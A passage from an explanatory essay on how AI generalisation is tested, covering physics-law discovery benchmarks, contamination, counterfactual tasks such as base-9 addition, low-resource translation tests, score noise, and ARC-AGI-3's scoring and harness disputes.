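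Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network plain numbers instead of bins. Small errors then tended to build up over a long prediction, but adding noise to the positions during training largely solved this. The resulting network predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they restricted how far back the network could look. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two and the force:

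next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

This is the formula for the three frames of the apple, rearranged. A network that sees only the most recent positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it must predict another way. Liu and colleagues report that its internal numbers then came to represent gravitational forces. These assumptions are much weaker than the ones Lemos and colleagues built in, and they would suit many physical systems. However, the researchers knew which law they were looking for. If they hadn't, they could not have told from the accuracy of the predictions alone that the network was still only fitting curves.

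### Equations that models can't recite

A language model can produce a famous law without inferring it from observations. Researchers have long tested equation-finding programs on the Feynman benchmark, 120 problems taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. *LLM-SR* (2024) found that the language model Mixtral could predict the text of these equations much more easily than that of newly designed ones. A system based on GPT-3.5 often reached a low error on the Feynman problems in a single pass. Both models were probably recalling the equations from memory.

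*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tries to prevent this with 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. According to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), some of the problems take a known equation and solve it for a different variable. For example, Newton's law of gravitation normally gives the force between two masses, but a problem could ask for the distance, which is √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. *A-SR* (2026) cautions that neither method completely removes the risk of recall. A rearranged equation may still contain recognisable parts, and the description of the problem can hint at the equation. If the description mentions two masses and a distance, a model could recognise Newton's law with little need for the data.

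*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes NewtonBench, a benchmark by Zheng, Tam and colleagues with 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. Each task is based on a known law that the designers have altered. The model chooses its own experiments, receives the results and has to state the altered equation. The law stands alone in some tasks and is part of a larger system in others.

A handful of observations can be enough when the form of the law is already known. Suppose gravity in some altered world follows k/r^n, and a model is given this form but not the values of k and n. The measured force is 8 at a distance of 1 and 1 at a distance of 2. Doubling the distance divided the force by eight, which is 2³, so n is 3 and k is 8. A third measurement at a distance of 4 should give 1/8, and if it doesn't, the assumed form is wrong.

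This works because someone has already done most of what titotal considers the hard part. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that NewtonBench gives the model the variables that matter in each task. In the experiments in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the measurements also contained no noise, and a law counted as correct even if its constants were wrong. An AI watching an apple fall would have neither a list of variables nor a way to change the distance.

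A newer test, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), is closer to the webcam story, except that the observer can intervene. Its basic scene is a room with three movable balls and a grey tile that affects nothing. Fourteen other scenes each change one law of everyday physics, and the model has to discover the change by exploring. It has to decide for itself what to look at, and the tile may or may not matter in these scenes.

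Other results from 2026 suggest that current systems can predict accurately without finding the right law. *EurekaBench* (2026) gave AI agents problems from real research, such as how turbulence affects the output of a fusion reactor or how ice shelves flow. The strongest agents came close to human scientists in predictive accuracy, and by some measures surpassed them, but scored much lower on whether their proposed mechanisms led to scientific insights. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which uses both published laws and altered versions of them, reports that models struggle to find equations that both fit the data and make scientific sense. Agents also often failed to submit the best law among their own candidates because they lacked a reliable way to judge them.

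When an agent fails to find a law, the score alone doesn't show whether it reasoned badly or its data were insufficient to determine the law. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) argues that earlier AI systems for scientific discovery don't test for this, and that NewtonBench guarantees a solution only if the model can gather a rich enough set of measurements. The paper's own test keeps the law the same and changes one aspect of how the agent may observe the system. The observations provably determine the law under one setting and provably don't under the other. An agent that confidently reports a single law under the second setting has made a mistake, even if that law is correct.

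## How generalisation beyond the training data is tested

When an AI agent reports a correct law of nature, it may have inferred the law from its measurements or remembered it from a textbook, and the answer looks the same either way. Training data is called contaminated when it contains test questions or very similar ones. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination because developers rarely publish the text they train on.

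Contamination sometimes means that the exact test questions were in the training data. This seems to have happened with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete MATH-500 problems from their opening words. More often, a model has seen thousands of similar questions. Pretraining is supposed to provide this practice, but it makes a high score weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore distinguish between generalising to new instances of a known task and generalising to new variants of the task.

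### Questions newer than the model

The simplest precaution is to test the model on questions written after its training data ended. The experiments with uninformative rewards used AIME 2025 for this purpose.

Testing a model on questions published after its training data was collected guarantees only that the exact questions are new. A competition problem from 2025 may be a problem from 2015 with different numbers. The new questions may also be harder than the old ones, which would lower scores even without contamination. Researchers can check for this by also testing a model whose training ended before either set appeared. If that model scores about the same on both sets, but a model trained after the older set appeared and before the newer one does much better on the older set, recall is the likely reason. The new questions and their answers also soon end up online and in the next model's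 training data, so later models need a new set.

### Addition in base 9

Another approach is to change the rules of a familiar task. For example, a test can use addition in base 9, which has no digit 9. A column that reaches nine carries a 1 to the left, so 58 + 24 is 83 instead of 82. Anyone who understands carrying can adapt to this, but relying on memorised base-10 sums gives the wrong answer here.

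Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks in this way. For example, they swapped the knights and bishops in chess and invented a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. When told to think step by step, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% of the time in base 9. To check whether the model had understood the instruction, the researchers asked it which number comes after a given one in base 9. It was right 90% of the time, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

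GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, so familiarity with a base mattered more than its similarity to ordinary arithmetic. But the models that did best on the ordinary tasks mostly did best on the altered ones too, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recall coexist in the models.

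Giving the model worked examples shows how far it can adapt:

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 88.7% |

A curve like this separates what the model could already do from what it could do with examples. Its shape hints at whether the model learned a skill or only identified one it already had, but doesn't show this directly. One worked sum can hardly teach base 8 from nothing, so the jump from 60% to 97% suggests that GPT-4 already had the skill and the example prompted it to use it. The slow rise in base 9 looks more like learning. In bases 11 and 16, the first example made performance worse, perhaps because these bases use letters as extra digits.

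The main objection is that an altered task may be harder. People who have practised base 10 all their lives would also make mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt if they had enough time, but they didn't test any people. Their results show that GPT-4 relied heavily on familiar conditions, but not that it did so more than a person would. Later models, including GPT-5 on *MatheMagic*, still had difficulty with altered rules.

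*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) uses "counterfactual" in a stricter, causal sense. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and the input 3 gives 10. To work out what the input 5 would have given, the model first has to infer from that one result that the hidden number is 7, and then run the program again with the new input to get 12. Two reasoning models, o4-mini and QwQ-32B, were nearly perfect when they only had to work out what a changed program would do, but got fewer than half of the problems right when they also had to infer something hidden from the result.

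### Rewriting school problems

Some tests keep a problem's rules and change only its wording or numbers. The best known is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which is based on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that had been online for years. According to *LPDS* (2026), 100 of these problems became templates in which names, numbers and other details can vary while the solution steps stay the same. A model that solves the original but fails when Sophie becomes Ahmed and 31 becomes 47 was probably relying on recall.

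*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a single clause to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and that in a separate study, reordering a problem's statements lowered it by over 30%. The first result attracted the most attention, and many readers took it as proof that language models can't reason.

Later work has weakened that conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the comparison between original and varied problems on models with public weights. For five of the models, the difference vanished under every version of the prompt tested. All the models had under 30 billion parameters and none was recent, so the result bears more on the original claim than on today's systems.

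*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested current systems on mathematics problems whose text had been altered in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models with public weights did much worse, and some, including Qwen3, fell to 0% on certain alterations. Part of the drop may come from trouble reading the altered text, because a model that takes in text as tokens can fail on scrambled letters, as GPT-3 did on reversed words, before it gets to any mathematics.

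A model that copes with one kind of alteration may fail on another. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses problems, so that the original answer is given and one of the original givens has to be found. For example, finding the number of apples in three bags of four becomes finding the number of bags when there are 12 apples in bags of four. Models often failed the reversed problems even when they had solved the GSM-Symbolic versions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior* applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The stronger models mostly coped with changes in format and wording, but they tended to answer questions with impossible premises instead of pointing out the mistake. An invented example of such a question is how many apples remain after someone eats five out of three.

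### New combinations and longer inputs

A test can also combine familiar parts in a new way. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used made-up words for this, which rules out recall of the answers. If "lug" is a blue dot, "lug fep" is three blue dots and "dax" is a red dot, then "dax fep" should be three red dots. People usually get this right from a few examples, and so did a transformer trained on a long series of such tasks in which the words changed meaning each time. The training tasks all came from one family of tiny languages. The result therefore shows that a standard network can learn to combine words systematically, but a model trained in the usual way may not do so.

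*OMEGA* (2025) separates three demands that mathematics tests usually mix together. Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to more complex problems of the same type. Compositional generalisation means combining methods learned separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and finding the roots of an equation. Transformative generalisation means taking a different approach, such as replacing a long list of cases with a shortcut that works backwards. Solving a school problem whose names and numbers have been changed requires none of the three, so a model could get a perfect score on GSM-Symbolic and still be unable to generalise in any of these ways.

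Length tests check whether a model can apply a rule to longer problems than those it was trained on. They are hard to interpret because accuracy falls with length even for a learner who knows the rule. With a 1% chance of error per step, a 100-step calculation is correct only 37% of the time. If GPT-4 had the same chance of a mistake in every column of the sums Wu and colleagues gave it, its accuracy on four-digit sums would be the square of its accuracy on two-digit sums. That predicts 15% in base 9, where the actual figure was 14.6%, and 55% in base 16, where it was 9.1%. Accumulated slips are therefore enough to explain the decline in base 9, but something else must have gone wrong in base 16.

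### Is reasoning a mirage?

When researchers train a model from scratch, they know what it has seen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) trains models this way in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, then tests them on tasks, lengths and formats that differ from the training data. Step-by-step reasoning worked on problems like those in training but failed as the problems became less similar. The paper concludes that such reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution because the models imitate patterns of reasoning they saw in training.

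Critics object that small models trained on narrow data may not represent large ones, and the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues give good reason to take this seriously. Their transformer could solve new tasks only after the number of training tasks passed a turning point, which an experimenter who stopped at 64 tasks would have missed. DataAlchemy's results come from one amount and variety of data, and a model pretrained on trillions of tokens may be past such a turning point.

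The mirage view is also hard to test on large models, because nobody outside the laboratory knows where their training distribution ends. If a model solves a strange problem, a defender of the view can always say that something similar must have been in the data. A proper test would have to specify in advance which problems count as outside the distribution. DataAlchemy's main advantage is that it makes this possible, but the conclusion applies with certainty only to the models trained there.

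*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests existing language models while keeping some of this control. The researchers generated pairs of artificial languages, put the complete grammar in the prompt and asked for translations. No model can have seen these languages, and the grammar always determines the answer. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and sentences got longer. In most of their errors, the models chose the wrong word, invented one or left one untranslated.

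### Learning Kalamang from one book

A real language can serve the same purpose if hardly anyone has written in it. Kalamang, from the Karas Islands in Indonesia, has about 200 speakers, and its first grammar appeared in 2022. In *true zero shot mt*, Ruder describes it as essentially absent from pretraining data. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues used it to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book. The prompt contained a word list, some translated sentences and a grammar book written for linguists rather than learners, and the model had to translate new sentences.

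*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results for translating English into Kalamang. The scores use chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a reference version. The best system in the original test reached 45.8, although the whole book didn't fit in its context window. A linguist given the same task reached 57.0. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire book in its context window, reached about 59.

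A model that has never seen Kalamang should fail without the book, so testing it without the book is a check for contamination. In Shaw and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 without any materials and 58.2 with the book. The language still seems largely unseen. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate Kalamang into English without help, and it scored only 12.0 on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts whole words.

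Did the models learn the grammar? Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, divided the book into its example sentences and words with their translations, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and its grammatical explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately. The scores are in chrF++:

| In the prompt | English into Kalamang | Kalamang into English |
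|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Translations into English were as good with the examples alone as with the whole book. Translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book, but most of this gap closed when the researchers laid out the examples more clearly and added word-by-word glosses. The scores also closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, which may be why the explanations helped at all. A small translation model fine-tuned on the same examples scored 34.2 into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the book. So the models learned mostly words and phrases from the prompt, and Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the models had used the explanations to translate.

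The original Kalamang test also used only 50 sentences in each direction, most of them short and easy, and the human translator may have learned from the test sentences while translating them. Shaw and colleagues ran a harder test with Kanuri, which has millions of speakers in Central Africa but little text online. They scanned a grammar that had never been digitised and had native speakers translate 2,000 new sentences. On everyday sentences, GPT-4.1 reached a chrF score of only 19.2 with the grammar's translated examples and a dictionary. A linguist working from the grammar and the dictionary reached 19.3. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the high scores in Kalamang probably owed a lot to easy sentences.

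Grammatical information can help models if someone else works out how it applies. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a step-by-step analysis of each sentence, generated from annotations by linguists. For Chintang, a language of Nepal, this raised chrF by up to 11.9 points over a prompt that listed the same rules in full, where the models only had to infer which rules applied where. Models trained to write such analyses themselves learned the format, but their analyses were full of errors.

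### How much of a score is luck

Few-shot scores depend on which examples the prompt contains. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini all the example sentences from the book as plain pairs, it scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang. When they picked five examples for each word of the sentence to be translated, it scored 38.9 with about a twentieth of the text. The order of the examples also matters, and eight examples can be ordered in 40,320 ways. A published score often reflects one set of examples in one order.

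Testing on more questions doesn't remove this kind of luck. If scores vary between sets of examples with a standard deviation of s, and a test uses k sets and n questions, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy. Say that s is 4 points and p is 80% (both figures are invented). With one set of examples and 400 questions, the standard error is 4.5 points. With 10,000 questions it is still 4.0, whereas five sets of examples and the original 400 questions reduce it to 2.7.

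Tests also often have too few questions to give precise scores. AIME has 30 problems a year, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Varying the numbers in 100 school problems can produce thousands of questions, but they cover only 100 kinds of problem, and a model that gets one version of a problem wrong may get every version wrong.

Small differences between strong models are especially hard to establish. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in emotional language. On GSM8K, accuracy fell significantly in 13 of 14 models with public weights. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and o3 consistently lost between one and three percentage points, but with 200 to 400 problems these losses were not statistically significant. If the rewriting changes 3% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, the net loss is two points. An 80% chance of detecting that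 loss at the usual 5% significance level requires about 780 problems if the model answers both versions of each one. If each condition uses different problems and accuracy is around 95%, it requires about 2,200 per condition. Testing many models also makes false positives more likely, because on average one in 20 models with no real effect will appear to have one.

### The right answer from the wrong rule

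Most tests score only the answers, so even a precise score may not show which rule the model used. If the list puzzle were tested only on short lists, a model that reversed them would get full marks even when the intended rule was swapping. *InductionBench* avoids this problem by requiring the model to give the rule itself, and the orbit experiments avoid it by searching for the formula behind a model's predictions.

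Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with their altered version of Python, which counts from one. GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 87.4% of 164 exercises in ordinary Python and 68.2% in the altered version. But many programs never refer to a position in a list, and for 111 of the exercises an ordinary Python program passes under either rule. Those exercises don't test whether the model followed the new rule. On the other 53, where ignoring it leads to failure, GPT-4 fell from 82.5% to 40.5%, more than twice the overall drop.

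## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

A system can become good at a task through long practice or through knowledge its designers built in, so its skill doesn't show how well it would learn something new. The AI researcher François Chollet made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. By "priors" he meant all the knowledge a system starts with, which is broader than the probabilities in Bayes' rule. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a card game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

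However, people and AI systems don't start with the same knowledge. Chollet therefore designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that should require only "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for ideas that people are born with or acquire in early childhood. This includes knowing that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, how to count and compare small quantities, and how to recognise when a shape is symmetrical or lies inside another. The puzzles contain no words and require no facts about the world, so a well-read person should have no advantage.

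### From grids to games

A typical task in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has about three example pairs of grids made of coloured squares. In one public task, the inputs show green outlines on a black background, and the outputs are the same pictures with the space inside every closed outline turned yellow. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts at the output, which must be right in every square. Each task has its own rule, so solving other tasks doesn't give the answer. Two people who tried the private evaluation tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task.

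The examples in such a task can also fit an unintended rule. If each example showed a single closed rectangle, the rule "turn a black square yellow if there is green on both its left and its right" would fit just as well as "fill what is enclosed". Only the first rule would fill a U shape, which is open at the top.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder rules. A shape may serve as a symbol. For instance, a small key in the corner may show which colour to give objects with one hole and which to give objects with two. Several rules may apply at once and affect each other. A rule may also depend on context, so that objects move left if the border is blue and right if it is red. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the designers kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved.

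ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, no longer includes examples. It consists of 135 small games, and the player has to find out both how a game works and what counts as winning. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and AI systems receive the same information, which includes the available actions but no instructions. After each action, an AI system receives a text version of the new picture and the number of the level it is on.

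In one game, coloured tiles move along horizontal tracks and a vertical loop. A player can learn by experimenting that moving one tile disturbs another, and that parking a tile on a side track until the other has passed helps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* divides what the games require into exploring, building a model of the environment, working out the goal, and planning. The player chooses what to observe, just as someone in the number game chooses which numbers to ask the program about, but each observation uses up an action and may make the situation worse.

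### How ARC Prize scores the games

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current formula for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)²

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level gets 0%. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number because the early levels are easy, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

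Say that a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions (the figures are invented). An AI completes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 25% and 0%, and its game score is

(1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 27%

It completed four levels out of five and got about a quarter of the marks. An AI could therefore score 30% overall by finishing every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline, or by matching people on 30% of the games and completing no levels in the others, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that it solved 30% of the games.

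An action is anything that changes the state of the game. ARC Prize does not count reasoning steps, tool calls or other internal operations, so an AI can reason for any length of time before it moves. The score therefore covers only one part of Chollet's definition, the experience a system needs within a new game. It leaves out computation and prior training.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize watches several people play each game for the first time. For each level, it ranks those who finished by the number of actions they took, fewest first, and uses the median player's count. If an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four finishers the baseline is the third player's count. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this because on at least one level, an early choice that nobody could have known was wrong could rule out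 the shortest solution. With such a strict baseline, this kind of luck could decide the score.

ARC Prize also began to allow up to 115% for a level that the AI completes in fewer actions than the baseline, so that one poor level no longer prevents an overall score of 100%. The extra 15% is easy to get, since an AI that takes 28 actions against a baseline of 30 gets nearly all of it.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize also revised or dropped games that were too hard. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. momom2 objects that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed and that the score can't measure superhuman play.

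The records of the 25 public games partly support this. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would have scored 48%. The blogger Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%, which is far too high for a typical player. Still, the choice of baseline can't explain a gap between 48% and less than 1%.

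The baseline also measures ordinary play, because the testers had little reason to save actions. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took. The AI systems aren't told how ARC Prize scores them either, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the baseline doesn't show how few actions people could manage if they tried.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

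ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models had improved slowly on the first test, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Scores then rose similarly on ARC-AGI-2 in little more than a year, and on ARC-AGI-3 in about six months.

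| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% to 87.5% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | – | 24% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | – | 54% | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | – | – | 0.37% or 0.50% |
| March to July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | – | 0.43% |
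| March to July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 72.1% | 1.5% |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 90% | Over 90% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | – | – | 62.7% |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | – | – | 99.9% |

The 2025 ARC-AGI-2 results differ greatly in cost per task. ARC Prize reports $0.20 for the competition entry, $2.20 for Opus 4.5 and $30 for the company Poetiq's system, which has a commercial model refine its answers repeatedly.

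The two figures for March 2026 come from different reports of the launch results. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, while Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (2026) gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting. The next scores are from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The Opus 5 scores are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

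ARC Prize measures official ARC-AGI-3 scores on a "semi-private" set of games that it doesn't publish. The public games are easier by design, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. In one run, Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private set.

Developers have released newer models since Astra. By November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking. Such rankings are a poor guide to how well a model does on ARC-AGI-3. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games, although OpenAI says it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

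### What a model may remember between moves

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may do during a test. The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, argued that the official harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was.

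OpenAI's models reason in private before each reply. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans and conclusions behind them. It had to work out the game again on every turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, which might contain the experiment that revealed a rule.

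OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the private reasoning and replacing the deletion of old material with "compaction", in which the model's software summarises a conversation that has become too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. The company pointed out that its models are trained with these settings and that its products use them.

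ARC Prize chose a plain harness because the benchmark is meant to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the people who build software around it. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness written by hand for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet argues that ordinary people manage new games without special guidance, so a generally intelligent system should too. A common harness also makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

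OpenAI has the better case on this point. The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses that contain advice about a game, but OpenAI's settings contain none. They only let the model keep its earlier thoughts, as every human tester could. If a model loses its train of thought after each move, the difference between its performance and a person's should not be attributed entirely to intelligence.

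OpenAI's comparison with Claude Opus 5 was weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score came from the easier public games, and Opus 5 had to use the official harness. In the same article, Chollet welcomed OpenAI's efforts to find the right way to test its models. He accepted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this tolerable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

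ARC Prize followed that policy with Astra in September and ran both versions itself on the semi-private games. With its Standard harness, the model could carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize published the score and the total cost for several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
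|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More reasoning per move made the runs cheaper, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Increasing reasoning effort from medium to maximum also raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness, but effort made practically no difference with the Provider Adapter. One would expect this if a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game on each turn and does so better when it thinks longer.

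The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% may also overstate the difference in play, because the formula squares the ratio of actions. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. The overall score doesn't show how much of the gap came from extra actions and how much from unfinished levels.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the proper result and reports that ARC Prize isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The headline overstates the harness's role, since the harness supplied memory and the model had to supply everything else. But 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with models that ran on a similar harness, and it is still twice the previous record.

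### Practice on similar games

Even if every game in the semi-private set is new to a model, the model may have practised extensively on similar games. The same issue arose with the first high score on ARC-AGI-1, which came from a version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in 2024. OpenAI had trained that version on three quarters of the public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training and have different rules from the test tasks, but a solver can learn from them what kinds of rule to expect.

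Later developers had more information about the ARC-AGI-3 games. By the time ARC Prize released its human data, people and programs had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company may have trained the model on similar puzzles, using human labels for useful actions and recoveries from mistakes, and rewards for finding rules. This is speculation, since Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

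Suppose a model has played thousands of small games in which a shrinking bar shows how many moves are left. When a new game has a shrinking bar, the model can guess what it means after one move, while someone who has never played a video game might need ten. This is a learned prior, as in the example of the bags of marbles. The model would need few actions in the new game because it had taken many in earlier games, which the score doesn't count. Small networks trained on ARC puzzles, such as Cognizant's, show that such practice can take the place of general knowledge.

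On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which had reached around 20%. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness puzzle with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined its rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought the pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on this type of game.

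Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. A puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness generally, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Both accounts could be true, because practice on one type of game can make a model better at all such games and best at those that most resemble its training. The most revealing detail is that the model stated the rules before its first move. It had not yet experimented in that game, so it relied on the picture and on what it already knew. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which lets it explore and plan with less help.

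Practice limits what the scores show about learning from few examples, but it doesn't make them worthless. Astra still needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games that ARC Prize hadn't published. People have had practice too, with video games and with a world of solid objects. But Chollet's definition depends on how much experience a skill required in total, and nobody outside the companies knows how many similar games their models have played. A fair test of wider generalisation would need a kind of environment that no developer had prepared for.

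### The rule behind a right answer

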